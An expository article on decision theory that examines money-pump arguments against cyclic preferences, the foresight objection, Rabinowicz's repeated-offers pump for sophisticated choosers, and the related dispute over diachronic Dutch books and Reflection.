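# The foresight objection to money pumps against intransitive preferences

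## Cyclic preferences and the standard money pump

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she wants and believes. Most of its formal models assume that her preferences are transitive, meaning that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. A money pump is a series of trades that exploits an agent whose preferences run in a circle instead. In each trade she pays a little to swap what she holds for something she prefers, and she ends up with what she started with and less money. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and economists have used money pumps to argue that circular preferences are irrational. The foresight objection is that an agent who knows the whole series beforehand stops trading before she loses anything.

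### Preference and transitivity

In this argument, a preference is an agent's comparison of two things, all things considered. "A ≻ B" means that she strictly prefers A to B. Strict preference is asymmetric, so A ≻ B rules out B ≻ A. "A ∼ B" means that she is indifferent between A and B, ranking them equally. Some theorists also allow that she may be unable to rank the two at all.

Full transitivity covers strict preference and indifference together: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists several weaker conditions. One of them is acyclicity, which bars only a chain of strict preferences that leads back to its own first member. An agent with cyclic preferences has just such a chain:

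A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

She also violates full transitivity. Given A ≻ B and B ≻ C, transitivity requires A ≻ C, but she has C ≻ A. Longer cycles are possible, but a cycle of three is enough for everything that follows.

Transitivity can fail without a cycle. A coffee drinker with a sweet tooth may be unable to taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes but able to taste the difference that two make. She is then indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefers three to one. Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that psychologists have found this pattern many times and often attribute it to perceptual thresholds. A trader would have trouble pumping her. She would pay to go from one lump to three, but her preferences do not require her to accept the swaps that would first bring her down from three lumps to one. Mongin concludes that the classic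 argument, however well it works against cycles, does not defend transitivity as a whole.

### The three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets his opening example in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank is worth more to her than the extra $500. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, with payments of $25, and credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The name "money pump" came ten years later.

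Such a candidate need not be erratic. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, traces many cycles to two ordinary habits. People compare things in pairs and in several respects at once, and they disregard differences too small to matter. Suppose the candidate settles every comparison by one simple rule. If the salaries differ by more than $750, she takes the better-paid post; if they differ by less, she takes the higher rank; and if the ranks are equal too, she takes whichever option gives her more money. Applied without exception, this rule yields A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. A person who weighs three criteria equally, and prefers whatever wins on two of them, can also have cyclic preferences, just as a committee can under majority voting.

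A case from the philosopher George Schumm doesn't even require trade-offs. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer cannot tell close shades apart, and she prefers one box to another if it has the nicer ball in one colour and the balls in the other two colours look the same to her. With suitable shades, the first box beats the second on red, the second beats the third on green, and the third beats the first on blue. Some philosophers conclude that intransitive preferences can be perfectly rational. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that transitivity constrains a rational person only in some cases. Davidson and his co-authors had granted that each of the candidate's reasons might be a good one on its own, but they denied that the reasons could ever justify holding all three preferences together.

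### The pump as a decision tree

The candidate holds contract A, and the dean makes her up to three offers, each at a price of $20. We can picture the series as a tree that forks at every offer, with one branch for acceptance and one for refusal. In the standard pump, acceptance leads to the next fork. Refusal leads to an end-point, because the dean then makes no further offers.

| Offer | She holds | She may trade for | If she refuses, she ends with |
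|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C, for $20 | A, nothing paid |
| 2 | C | B, for another $20 | C, $20 paid |
| 3 | B | A, for another $20 | B, $40 paid |

If she accepts all three offers, she reaches the tree's fourth end-point, where she holds contract A and has paid $60. Before the first offer, she holds contract A and has paid nothing. This is the status quo, which she keeps if she declines every offer.

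Which end-point she reaches depends on how she chooses as well as on what she prefers. A myopic chooser judges each offer as if it were the only one she would ever get. At the first fork, she can trade her current post for an assistant professorship that pays $1,000 more. The $20 fee is small by comparison, so she trades. At the second fork, the dean offers her a better title for $500 less in salary and another $20 fee, and she trades again. The third offer is a still better title, again for $500 less in salary and a $20 fee. She accepts and ends up with her original contract, $60 poorer.

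She never acted against her preference between the two contracts on offer. Since she still prefers C to A, the dean can begin again. Rabinowicz distinguishes indefinite pumps, which run until the agent is ruined, from short ones, which stop after a fixed number of rounds. One round is enough for the argument, because she already ends with something plainly worse, by her own standards, than what she could have had by refusing at the start.

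### What the pump assumes

The walk through the tree depended on the candidate's preferences staying the same. If she had changed her mind about rank and salary between the second and third offers, she might have had a transitive ranking at every moment, and her loss would be due to the change. Davidson and colleagues met this worry by treating preferences as dispositions that last over time, so that particular choices are only evidence of them. Gustafsson likewise holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout. Several critics have objected that an agent must be free to revise her preferences when she foresees the loss. Gustafsson's answer, that the pump has achieved its purpose if she has to give up the cycle to escape it, seems right as far as it goes.

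She must also be able to tell which of any two contracts she prefers. The myopic chooser needs to know nothing else, not even that a second offer will follow the first.

The remaining assumption concerns the size of the payments. An agent who prefers C to A by a hair might refuse to pay even $20 for the exchange, and the pump would never start. The candidate's rule shows how this could happen. Had she set her threshold at exactly $1,000, the fee would have brought the difference in her first year's income down to $980, and she would have kept the full professorship. So the argument needs preferences with some margin in them. With $20 paid at each trade, and "A − 60" standing for contract A with $60 lost, her preferences must satisfy

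C − 20 ≻ A,  B − 40 ≻ C − 20,  A − 60 ≻ B − 40.

With a threshold of $750 they do. The candidate must also mind the loss, so that A ≻ A − 60. This condition could fail for someone who disregards small differences, because if she didn't care about $60, she would have lost nothing that mattered to her. But the candidate puts rank ahead of a $500 difference only when the contracts differ in rank, and when two contracts carry the same rank she takes the one with more money.

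The argument assumes a margin, meaning that an agent who strictly prefers one thing to another should be willing to give up something, however little, to get it. Gustafsson treats this as a requirement of rationality in its own right. Without it, an agent could keep her cyclic preferences and simply never pay for anything. The assumption can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the goods traded must combine with money into packages the agent can compare, and that at every step some loss must be small enough to be worth the exchange, regardless of what she has already paid. If an agent cares only about goods that come in indivisible units, perhaps no payment is small enough. For such an agent, Gustafsson proposes replacing the sure payment with a gamble. At the last trade she receives a lottery that usually gives her A and occasionally gives her A with a unit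 lost, at odds so favourable that she still prefers the lottery to B. The exploiter risks nothing, though he gets paid only occasionally.

Since a single payment makes the point as well as three, much of the literature drops the other two. The dean makes the first two trades free and takes his $60 at the third. Write A− for contract A with a small sum lost. The offers are then C for A, B for C, and A− for B, and the four end-points of the tree are A, C, B and A−. The margin assumption shrinks to

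A ≻ A− ≻ B.

It is natural to add C ≻ A−, since a candidate who prefers C to the full professorship is unlikely to change her mind when the professorship comes with a loss. The myopic chooser still accepts all three offers and finishes with A−. The argument works however small her loss is, because she could have kept the full professorship without losing anything. The loss can be in money or in anything else she cares about, as long as everything else stays the same.

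Gustafsson also uses small payments to extend the money pump to the coffee drinker, whose preferences contain no cycle. She prefers three lumps to one by some margin, so she prefers three lumps for a cent to one lump free. She is indifferent between two lumps free and three lumps free, so she should prefer two lumps free to three lumps for a cent. This preference also has some margin, so she still prefers two lumps when they cost a fraction of a cent. By the same reasoning, she prefers one lump free to two lumps for a fraction of a cent. She now has a strict cycle among one lump free, two lumps for a fraction of a cent and three lumps for a cent, which a trader can exploit.

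The weak point is the step from a tie to a strict preference, which, as Gustafsson admits, is a small instance of transitivity. Someone indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston may well remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. An earlier construction by Gustafsson avoided that step by building lotteries from the tied options, but Mongin showed that it fails for some agents whose preferences among the prizes depend on which event occurs. The dispute about foresight concerns strict cycles, and the case against those needs neither the step nor the lotteries.

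### Two claims in one argument

Proponents of the argument take the $60 loss to bear on rationality because they think preferences exist to guide action and can therefore be criticised for the actions they lead to. Rabinowicz separates two claims in what he calls the orthodox view. Exploitability is the claim that someone can use an agent with cyclic preferences as a money pump, bringing her back through a series of exchanges to what she had, but with less money. Irrationality is the further claim that this vulnerability shows her preferences to be irrational.

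A critic can reject either claim without rejecting the other. Proponents of the foresight objection deny exploitability, at least for an agent who foresees the whole series of offers. Rabinowicz came to accept that even such an agent can be exploited, but he doubted that this proves irrationality, because there can be good reasons for an attitude that costs its owner money.

Both claims differ from the argument to which Davidson and colleagues gave most weight. They held that an agent chooses rationally only if she prefers no other available option to the one she picks. If the candidate is offered all three contracts at once, she cannot meet this condition, because whichever contract she picks, she prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they told the story of the dean to show that the candidate pays for what she could have kept for free. He thinks they meant to illustrate that she would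 regret any choice from the three. Their argument also assumes that preferences between pairs carry over to a choice among three, which Rabinowicz questions. A person might prefer A to B when those are the only options and still regard A, B and C as equally worthy of choice when all are available. The money pump avoids this dispute because the candidate never chooses among more than two contracts at a time.

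The pump must exploit the agent in the strict sense that she knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free by declining every offer. The myopic candidate pays, but so far nobody has told her about the second and third offers. If she loses $60 only because the dean knew what was coming and she did not, the fault may lie in her information rather than her preferences.

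## The view that foresight stops the pump

People with transitive preferences often lose money to better-informed traders. Suppose a woman sells her umbrella for $10 on a clear morning to a man who has read the weather forecast, then buys it back from him for $15 when it rains at noon. She lost $5 because he knew the forecast and she didn't, so her loss gives us no reason to think her preferences are circular.

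For the same reason, Rabinowicz holds that a loss in a money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if it is a loss by her own standards, given the information she had. She must therefore know at least as much as the person who exploits her, including any plan he is following. So the dean lays all three contracts on the desk and announces the series before the candidate trades anything. He will offer C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and he will make no further offers once she refuses one.

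Defenders of the money pump accept this condition. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, hold that the argument has no plausibility unless the agent knows the sequence of offers in advance. The exploiter's motives do not matter. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replaces the dean with an ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, who announces every trade beforehand and lets his customer name her own price. He may be a kindly old man who wants everyone to have the flavour they like, but a customer who takes every trade still finishes with her original pint and less money.

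Knowing every offer in advance does not by itself protect the candidate from the pump. Gustafsson describes a naive chooser, who considers all the outcomes she could reach, picks one that seems worth choosing and pursues it without asking whether she will follow through. The possible outcomes here are A, B, C and A−. A naive candidate rules out A−, because she prefers A to it and to everything it beats. She can't rule out A, B or C in that way, so she may aim for any of them. If she aims for B, she accepts the first two offers and holds B. She can no longer get A, and since she prefers A− to B, she accepts the third offer too. She has then paid to get back the contract she began with.

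Her mistake was to leave her own later behaviour out of the plan. Before the first trade, she could have predicted that she would trade B for A− when the dean offered it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore use "foresight" to mean both knowing the offers in advance and using that knowledge prudently.

### Schick's objection and its successors

Later writers usually quote Frederic Schick's statement of the objection, from his 1986 paper *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who takes them all, even though each bet looks fair on its own. Rabinowicz credits Schick with showing that anyone with a little logical insight can avoid such a book when the bets are offered all at once. Such a person can add up the bets, see that together they guarantee a loss, and decline them all while still considering each one fair, because a whole made of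 valuable parts need not itself be valuable.

Schick also thought that someone facing a money pump could protect himself by refusing a trade once he sees where the trades are taking him. In a line Rabinowicz quotes, Schick says that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders". If that is right, the standard pump is evidence that myopia is irrational, but not that cyclic preferences are. Dougherty explains that if foresight lets the agent avoid the self-defeating trades, nobody can call her preferences irrational for leading her to make them.

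Thomas Schwartz published a detailed treatment in the same year, in *The Logic of Collective Choice*. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, counts him among the first to examine the issue closely, and reports that critics have usually taken the money pump to require an agent who anticipates nothing. Mongin finds such an agent implausible, and more so with each round. Someone with intransitive preferences might lose a few banknotes before she caught on, but she would hardly go bankrupt.

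He also points out that, to condemn cyclic preferences, proponents of the money pump must show that giving them up is the only way to be safe from the dean. Everyone can agree that a candidate without cyclic preferences would be safe, other things being equal, but that is not enough. A critic therefore needs to show only that an agent can keep her cyclic preferences without losing money, not that those preferences are sensible or useful.

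These early replies did not explain how the agent decides when to stop. Edward McClennen supplied a method in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that money pumps work only against myopic choosers, and that a sophisticated chooser, who predicts her later choices and reasons back from them, escapes. He thought sophisticated choice was a worse policy than resolutely sticking to a plan, so his claim that it stops the pump carries more weight than an advocate's would. Rabinowicz argued for the same result in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), and later noted some minor mistakes in McClennen's version.

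In 2000, Rabinowicz called this the modern view and described the orthodox one as quite unpopular. Even writers who know of pumps that foresight cannot stop accept that it stops the standard pump. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, concludes that an agent with cyclic preferences who uses backward induction has nothing to fear from the standard pump. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, agrees, then turns to a pump of a different design.

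### Solving the standard pump

The trades in a money pump, unlike the bets in a package, come one at a time. When the dean makes his first offer, the candidate can either refuse, which ends the series, or accept contract C. The value of accepting depends on whether she will keep C or trade it away, so she needs to know what she will do when the dean offers her B.

A sophisticated chooser answers that question by backward induction. She starts with the last offer she could face, where she has nothing left to predict, and works out what she would do. She uses that answer to decide what she would do at the offer before it, and so on back to the choice in front of her. To do this, she must know the whole decision tree and her own preferences, and expect those preferences to stay the same. She must also trust herself to choose rationally later, an assumption that critics of backward induction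 dispute, mainly for longer series of offers.

The candidate's preferences are

A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A,  and C ≻ A−.

At the third offer, she would hold B and the dean would offer her A−. She prefers A− to B, so she would accept. She once held A and could have kept it without losing anything, but that doesn't affect this choice, because she can no longer get A. This reasoning relies on the principle that what is rational at a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from it, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability.

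At the second offer, she would hold C and the dean would offer her B. She prefers B to C, but she has just worked out that she would go on to trade B for A−. Accepting B would therefore leave her with A− instead of C. She prefers C to A−, so she would refuse.

At the first offer, she holds A and the dean offers her C. She now knows that she would keep C if she took it. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.

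| Offer | If she refuses, she ends with | If she accepts, she ends with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: A− for B | B | A− | Accept |
| 2: B for C | C | A− | Refuse |
| 1: C for A | A | C | Accept |

The sophisticated chooser makes one trade and stops. The table's third column shows why she behaves differently from the myopic chooser, who has the same preferences. At each offer, the myopic chooser compares the two contracts on the desk, while the sophisticated chooser compares the two she could finish with. At the second offer, she therefore compares C with A−, even though the dean is offering B.

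If the dean charges $20 for every trade, as he did in the original story, the outcome is the same except that she ends with C, the assistant professorship, and has paid $20. The dean has made money, but he hasn't exploited her, because she prefers C with $20 lost to A with nothing lost, and she had no way to get C for free.

She passes up a trade she would have liked, since she prefers B to C and the dean was willing to exchange them. Some philosophers ask whether refusing such a trade is itself a loss. But she pays nothing by refusing, and the dean cannot extract the $60.

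### The popular version

Many people who give the foresight objection say that the agent would refuse the first trade. In Dougherty's example, Mr Whippee's customer starts with a pint of vanilla. She refuses the first trade because she reasons that refusing will leave her with her vanilla and all her money, whereas accepting will eventually leave her with her vanilla and no money.

The claim that accepting the first trade leads to the loss is false for a sophisticated chooser. She loses only if she keeps trading, and she can predict that she will not. In the standard pump, she can take what she prefers at the first offer and turn down the next.

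The customer's reasoning would be correct for someone who looks ahead today but expects to become myopic tomorrow. Suppose the candidate knows that once she leaves the dean's office with contract C, she will judge every further offer on its own. She then predicts that she will take B and after it A−. Accepting C would therefore leave her with A−, while refusing it would leave her with A, so she should refuse. But an agent who expects to stay as prudent as she is now has no reason to turn C down.

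It is unclear which version Schick had in mind. Gustafsson, in his one-syllable paper, credits him with the solution in which the agent trades A for C and then stops. The sentences Rabinowicz and Dougherty quote from Schick are less definite. In one the person may well reject "the offer", and in another he may "refuse to pay for any further deals", so he could make a deal or two first.

Both versions block the standard pump and keep the dean from getting his $60. The important difference is what the agent gives up by being careful. On the popular version, she stays away from the dean and never gets C, though she prefers it to what she has. On the sophisticated version, she ends with something she prefers to her original contract, so it would be hard to say that her caution leaves her worse off, at least compared with where she started.

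### When she does refuse the first trade

A sophisticated chooser sometimes refuses the first offer. Suppose her preferences cycle through three options, the offers follow that cycle, and a refusal ends the series. She then accepts an offer if an odd number of offers remain, counting the current one, and refuses it if an even number remain.

This is because, in a three-option cycle, one trade always takes her to something she prefers to what she was holding, but two trades in a row always take her to something she likes less, since two steps up the cycle end at the same option as one step down. Two trades take her from A to B, from B to C, or from C to A, and in each case she prefers the option she started with. This assumes that the payments are too small to reverse any of these preferences.

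When one offer remains, accepting it means making exactly one trade, so she accepts. When two remain, she predicts that she would accept the last one, so accepting now would mean making two trades, and she refuses. When three remain, she predicts that she would refuse the next, so accepting now means making one trade, and she accepts. When four remain, she predicts that she would accept the next offer and refuse the one after it, so accepting now would again mean making two trades, and she refuses. By the same reasoning, in any longer series she accepts when an odd number of offers remain, because accepting leads to one trade, and refuses when an even number remain, because accepting leads to two.

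The cases of two, three and four offers look like this. C− is contract C minus the same small sum as in A−.

| Offers announced | What she would do, from the last offer back to the first | She ends with |
|---|---|---|
| C for A, B for C | Take B; refuse C | A |
| C for A, B for C, A− for B | Take A−; refuse B; take C | C |
| C for A, B for C, A− for B, C− for A− | Take C−; refuse A−; take B; refuse C | A |

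With two offers, the dean can't bring her back to her original contract, but he could leave her with B, which she likes less than A. She sees that she would take B at the second offer, so she keeps A. In this case the popular version of the objection is right.

The four-offer series adds one trade to the end of the standard pump. At the fourth offer she would exchange A− for C−, since she prefers C to A and the same sum is missing from both. At the third offer she would hold B, and accepting A− would lead to C−. She prefers B to C, and even more to C−, so she would refuse. At the second offer she would therefore take B and keep it. Accepting C at the first offer would thus leave her with B. She prefers A to B, so she refuses the first offer and keeps A, the full professorship.

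So a single extra offer, which she would never reach, changes what she does at the start. The same pattern determines what she does when the dean plans several full rounds of three offers each. She makes one trade if there is one round, refuses immediately if there are two rounds (six offers), and makes one trade again if there are three (nine offers). If the dean intends to go on for ever, she has no last offer to reason back from, and Gustafsson remarks that it is then unclear how the induction could begin.

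Because the outcome depends on the number of offers, equal knowledge has to include the length of the series. Suppose the dean announces three offers but means to make only two. The candidate accepts C, expecting to refuse B because it would lead to A−. When the dean offers B, he tells her that it is the last offer. She now takes it, since she prefers B to C and nothing will follow. She ends with B, although she prefers A and could have kept it. Each choice was sensible given what she knew, but the dean made her worse off by her own standards by misleading her about the number of offers.

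The pattern need not hold for longer cycles. With four options, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, the offers run from A to D, then to C, then to B. Two trades take her from A to C, but the cycle does not determine how she ranks A and C. When the dean makes only two offers, she will accept both if she prefers C to A, but refuse the first if she prefers A to C.

Even in a cycle of three, the result for the standard pump assumed that she prefers C to A−. Rabinowicz considers this preference reasonable, but he also examines the case where she prefers A− to C, while still preferring A to A−. At the third offer, she trades B for A− as before. At the second, accepting B leads to A− and refusing it leaves her with C, so this time she would accept. Accepting C at the first offer would therefore lead to all three trades and leave her with A−. She prefers A, so she refuses the first offer.

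Few candidates would have this ranking, but the variant helps the critic because it shows that the money pump's defender can't make the sophisticated chooser complete the circle by changing how she ranks C and A−. With one ranking she makes a single trade, and with the other she makes none.

### A more short-sighted kind of foresight

Backward induction requires the agent to think through the entire series. In Mongin's version of the objection, the candidate looks only one step ahead.

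In the standard pump, such a candidate would treat the second offer as the last. She would expect to trade C for B, so she would conclude that accepting C would leave her with B. Because she prefers A to B, she would refuse the first trade. She reasons as though two offers remain, however many there really are, unless she is already at the last one.

Mongin uses a slightly different arrangement, in which a head of department charges the candidate $25 each time for the right to choose between two of the contracts. The head first offers her the choice between B and C. She foresees that she would soon give up B to get A, so paying for B looks pointless, and she plans to wait and buy only the choice between A and B. When that choice comes up, she foresees that she would give up A to get C, so paying again looks pointless. The same happens with the choice between C and A, so she pays nothing.

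Mongin admits that this reasoning is incomplete. While she waits, the candidate plans to spend $25 on contract A, although she knows she could have C, which she prefers, for the same price. He therefore adds a dominance rule, that one should never pay for an option when one knows a better one is available at the same price. In a cycle, there is a better contract than each one on offer, so the rule forbids every payment. He notes that his discussion depends on letting the candidate make no choice at all.

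Backward induction does not require a dominance rule, and it leaves the candidate with a contract she prefers to the one she brought. Mongin himself calls one-step anticipation a perhaps implausible hypothesis, but it shows that the dean's standard pump works only on a candidate who cannot foresee even the next offer.

### Why she never ends up worse off

Solving trees one at a time cannot show that foresight defeats every pump of this design, because the dean could always try a longer cycle or more rounds. Rabinowicz therefore proves the result for any number of options in the cycle and any number of rounds, as long as the agent is never indifferent between the outcomes she has to compare.

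If the agent refuses the first offer, the series ends and she keeps the status quo. If she accepts, she will go on to make the choices that backward induction prescribes. She has already correctly predicted these choices, so she knows which outcome accepting will lead to. She accepts only if she prefers that outcome to the status quo, so she ends with either the status quo or something she prefers to it.

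The dean therefore cannot bring her to A−. She prefers A to A− and would never make a first trade that she knew would end there. The proof holds however she ranks the other options, and it explains why the odd series, the even series and Rabinowicz's variant were all harmless.

Rabinowicz also proves that she stops trading before completing a single round. Suppose instead that she completes at least one round, paying $20 at each trade. She then ends up with an option she already held during the first round, when she had paid less. She could have kept it at that point by refusing the next offer. Since she correctly predicts where further trading leads, and prefers more money when everything else is equal, she would have refused, and so would not have completed the round.

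In the example of the dean's contracts, suppose the candidate starts with A and makes five trades, to C, B, A, C and finally B, paying $100 in total. After the second trade, she already held B and had paid only $40. She could foresee that accepting the dean's third offer would leave her with B again but $100 poorer instead of $40, so she would have stopped there.

Both of Rabinowicz's proofs rely on the rule that a refusal ends the offers. The proof that the agent completes no round requires every refusal in the first round to be final, so that she can keep whatever she has at that point. The proof that she never ends up worse off requires only the first refusal to be final, because she can then secure the status quo by refusing the first offer, and she has already taken into account any harm that later offers could do.

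Without a guarantee that the agent keeps A if she refuses the first trade, the proof fails at its first step. She would still accept that trade only if she preferred its predicted outcome to the predicted outcome of refusing. But refusing might now lead, through her own later choices, to an outcome other than A, and the trade's outcome could be better than that one but worse than A. Dougherty points out that the popular version depends on the same guarantee, since the customer counts on keeping her vanilla if she declines the first trade. If a dean returns with another offer after the agent refuses, she can no longer count on keeping what she has.

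## The view that a persistent exploiter defeats foresight

In 1995 Rabinowicz agreed with McClennen that a sophisticated chooser with cyclic preferences was safe from money pumps. He gave up that view in the autumn of 1997, while thinking about an early version of Sobel's paper. If the dean keeps making offers after a refusal, a candidate who knows the dean's whole plan and uses backward induction makes every trade and ends up paying for the contract she started with. Rabinowicz published the new pump in 2000, and Sobel included it in his own paper a year later.

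### The repeated-offers pump

The dean again lays out the three contracts and announces what he will do. His offers are the same as before: C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. This time, however, he will make one offer at each of three stages and then stop, whatever the candidate does. If she accepts an offer, he moves on to the next one, and if she refuses, he repeats it at the next stage.

She will make three choices, and the later ones depend on what she chose earlier. The tree therefore contains seven possible choices, one at the first stage, two at the second and four at the third. Because the trades come in a fixed order, the contract she ends with depends only on how many she makes. She keeps A if she makes no trades, and ends with C after one, B after two and A− after three.

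In the standard pump she can be sure of keeping A by refusing once, but against a persistent exploiter she keeps A only if she refuses three times in a row.

To solve the tree, she starts with the four choices she might face at the third stage. No offers will follow, so she can just compare the two contracts. If she has accepted twice, she holds B and the dean offers A−. If she has accepted once and refused once, in either order, she holds C and he offers B. If she has refused twice, she holds A and he offers C. In every case she prefers what he offers, so she would accept.

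Suppose first that she accepted C at the first stage, so that the dean offers her B at the second. If she accepts, she will later trade B for A−. If she refuses, he will offer B again at the third stage and she will take it then. She is therefore choosing between A− and B, and since she prefers A−, she accepts. She refused this offer in the standard pump, but here refusing would only postpone the trade for B.

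Suppose instead that she refused C at the first stage. She still holds A, and the dean offers C again. If she accepts it now, she will trade it for B at the third stage. If she refuses, he will offer C once more and she will take it. She prefers ending up with B to ending up with C, so she accepts.

At the first stage, if she accepts C, she will make the other two trades and end with A−. If she refuses, she will accept the two offers that follow and end with B. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts C.

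| Stage | Her choices so far | The offer | If she refuses, she ends with | If she accepts, she ends with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accepted, accepted | A− for B | B | A− | Accept |
| 3 | Accepted, refused | B for C | C | B | Accept |
| 3 | Refused, accepted | B for C | C | B | Accept |
| 3 | Refused, refused | C for A | A | C | Accept |
| 2 | Accepted | B for C | B | A− | Accept |
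| 2 | Refused | C for A | C | B | Accept |
| 1 | None | C for A | B | A− | Accept |

So the candidate makes all three trades and ends with A−, although she could have kept A by declining every offer. If the dean charges $20 for each trade, she ends up with her original contract and $60 less. She makes the same trades as the myopic chooser, even though she knew before the first trade how the series would end.

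The calculation never compares C with A−, so, unlike in the standard pump, it makes no difference which of the two she prefers.

### Any number of stages, and any cycle

Rabinowicz proves that the agent accepts every offer, however many options the cycle contains and however many stages the dean plans. The proof assumes that each trade moves her one step up the cycle for a small payment, and that she still prefers the next option at that price, no matter how much she has already paid.

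At the last stage, the dean offers her something she prefers to what she holds, and nothing will follow. She accepts.

Now take any earlier stage, with *m* stages after it, and suppose that she would accept at all of those, whatever she did before. She will make *m* + 1 more trades if she accepts now and *m* if she refuses. Accepting therefore leaves her one step further up the cycle, with one more payment made. By assumption she prefers that outcome, so she accepts. Since the result holds for the last stage, it also holds for the stage before it, and so on back to the first.

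When the dean repeats his offers, each refusal reduces her total number of trades by exactly one, so she always compares two neighbouring options in the cycle. Unlike in the standard pump, her choices therefore don't alternate with the number of offers. The proof also covers longer cycles, because she never has to compare options whose ranking the cycle leaves open.

The candidate's rule for comparing contracts satisfies the assumption about payments. The two outcomes she compares differ by only one $20 fee, however many she has already paid, and $20 is too little to move any salary difference across her $750 threshold. If the dean plans two full rounds, the candidate makes six trades and pays $120.

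Her outcome still depends on the number of stages. With two stages, she ends with B and has paid $40. She would rather have kept A, but she hasn't paid for something she already had, so she isn't exploited in the strict sense. The dean brings her back to her original contract only when the number of stages is a multiple of the number of options in the cycle.

### Why she does not refuse three times

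An obvious objection is that nobody forces the candidate to trade. The decision tree allows her to refuse three times, keep the full professorship, and leave with her money. The argument depends on this being possible, because otherwise she would not be paying for something she could have kept for free.

But she has to consider what would happen if she tried to keep A. Suppose she has refused C twice and the dean offers it for the last time. She prefers C to A, and no further offers can turn the trade against her, so she takes it. Her plan would therefore fail by the third stage. In fact it would fail at the second, because she would foresee taking C at the third and would rather take it immediately, while she still has time to exchange it for B. So if she refused C at the first stage in order to keep A, she would end up with B, and she prefers even A− to B.

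A candidate with transitive preferences does not have this problem. Suppose a colleague cares first about rank, and about money only when the rank is the same. She prefers A to both B and C. At the third stage, after two refusals, she would refuse again, because she prefers A to C. Knowing this, she would also refuse at the first and second stages, so she keeps A however often the dean repeats his offer. Both candidates could plan to keep refusing, but only the colleague can predict that she would carry out the plan.

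This prediction assumes that deciding on a plan does not change what the candidate will prefer or do later. Defenders of resolute choice reject that assumption. Sobel agrees that a capacity for resolute choice would save the agent, but he considers the lack of it a misfortune, not a fault.

### The same dispute about bets

Philosophers who study rational belief had already argued about whether an agent can escape exploitation by refusing early. Their dispute concerned Reflection, a principle Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984. It requires a person's present confidence to match the confidence she expects to have later. On the supposition that she will be 70 per cent confident of rain tomorrow morning, she should already be 70 per cent confident of it. Defenders argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose.

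Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives an example in which violating Reflection seems perfectly sensible. While sober, a woman is certain that she can't drive safely after ten drinks. She is equally certain that after ten drinks she would be sure she could. She thinks there is an even chance that she will drink that much tonight. A bookie offers her these two bets, the second only if she gets drunk:

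| | She stays sober | She gets drunk and can drive safely | She gets drunk and cannot drive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Second bet | Not offered | +1 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When sober, she thinks she is equally likely to win 2 units or lose 1 on the first bet, so she values it at half a unit on average. Once drunk, she feels certain of winning the second bet. Each bet looks good to her when the bookie offers it, but if she takes every bet that looks good, she loses 1 unit in every case.

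Maher replied that a woman who looks ahead would not take the first bet. She knows that if she takes it and gets drunk, she will take the second too, so she can see that accepting leads to a certain loss. If she declines, she loses nothing. Maher credits the point to Isaac Levi, who made it in 1987. Like Mr Whippee's customer in the popular version of the foresight objection, the woman protects herself by refusing the first offer, and she relies on no further offers following.

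Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, asked why the exploiter should give up just because the woman in Maher's example refuses the first bet. He could come back later and offer the second bet anyway. She would still take it if she got drunk, and by her sober estimate she would lose 3 units. Since she has an even chance of getting drunk, declining the first bet means an expected loss of 1.5, while taking it means a certain loss of 1. If she judges by expected value, she takes the first bet, although she knows that she will lose.

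Skyrms developed his reply for a different principle, conditionalization, which is a rule for revising degrees of belief in response to new evidence. In his case, accepting the early bets and refusing them have the same expected cost. He breaks the tie by having the exploiter pay a small premium on every transaction, so the agent prefers to start early and make more transactions. Skyrms writes that "deciding now not to bet ever is not an option" because she knows she will find the later offer fair when it comes. The candidate's plan to refuse three times fails for a similar reason.

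Skyrms also shows that an exploiter who shares the agent's initial beliefs, and revises them by conditionalization, expects to profit from returning. This matters because the agent might reasonably expect him to stay away if returning would cost him money. A dean who charges $20 for every trade has a similar motive, since each repeated offer brings him another fee. In the simplified pump, only the third trade costs anything, and the candidate can no longer reach it after one refusal, so a dean interested only in money would have no reason to continue. The calculation requires only that the candidate knows he will continue, whatever his reasons.

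Rabinowicz compared his pump with a persistent bookmaker in his 2000 paper, and learned of Skyrms's reply only after finishing the paper. He accepted that the parallel is imperfect. The woman in Maher's example loses because she expects her judgement to get worse, and when sober she would reject the choice she will make when drunk. The candidate expects no such change. She will have the same preferences at the third stage as she has now, so she cannot blame her loss on drink or a change of mind.

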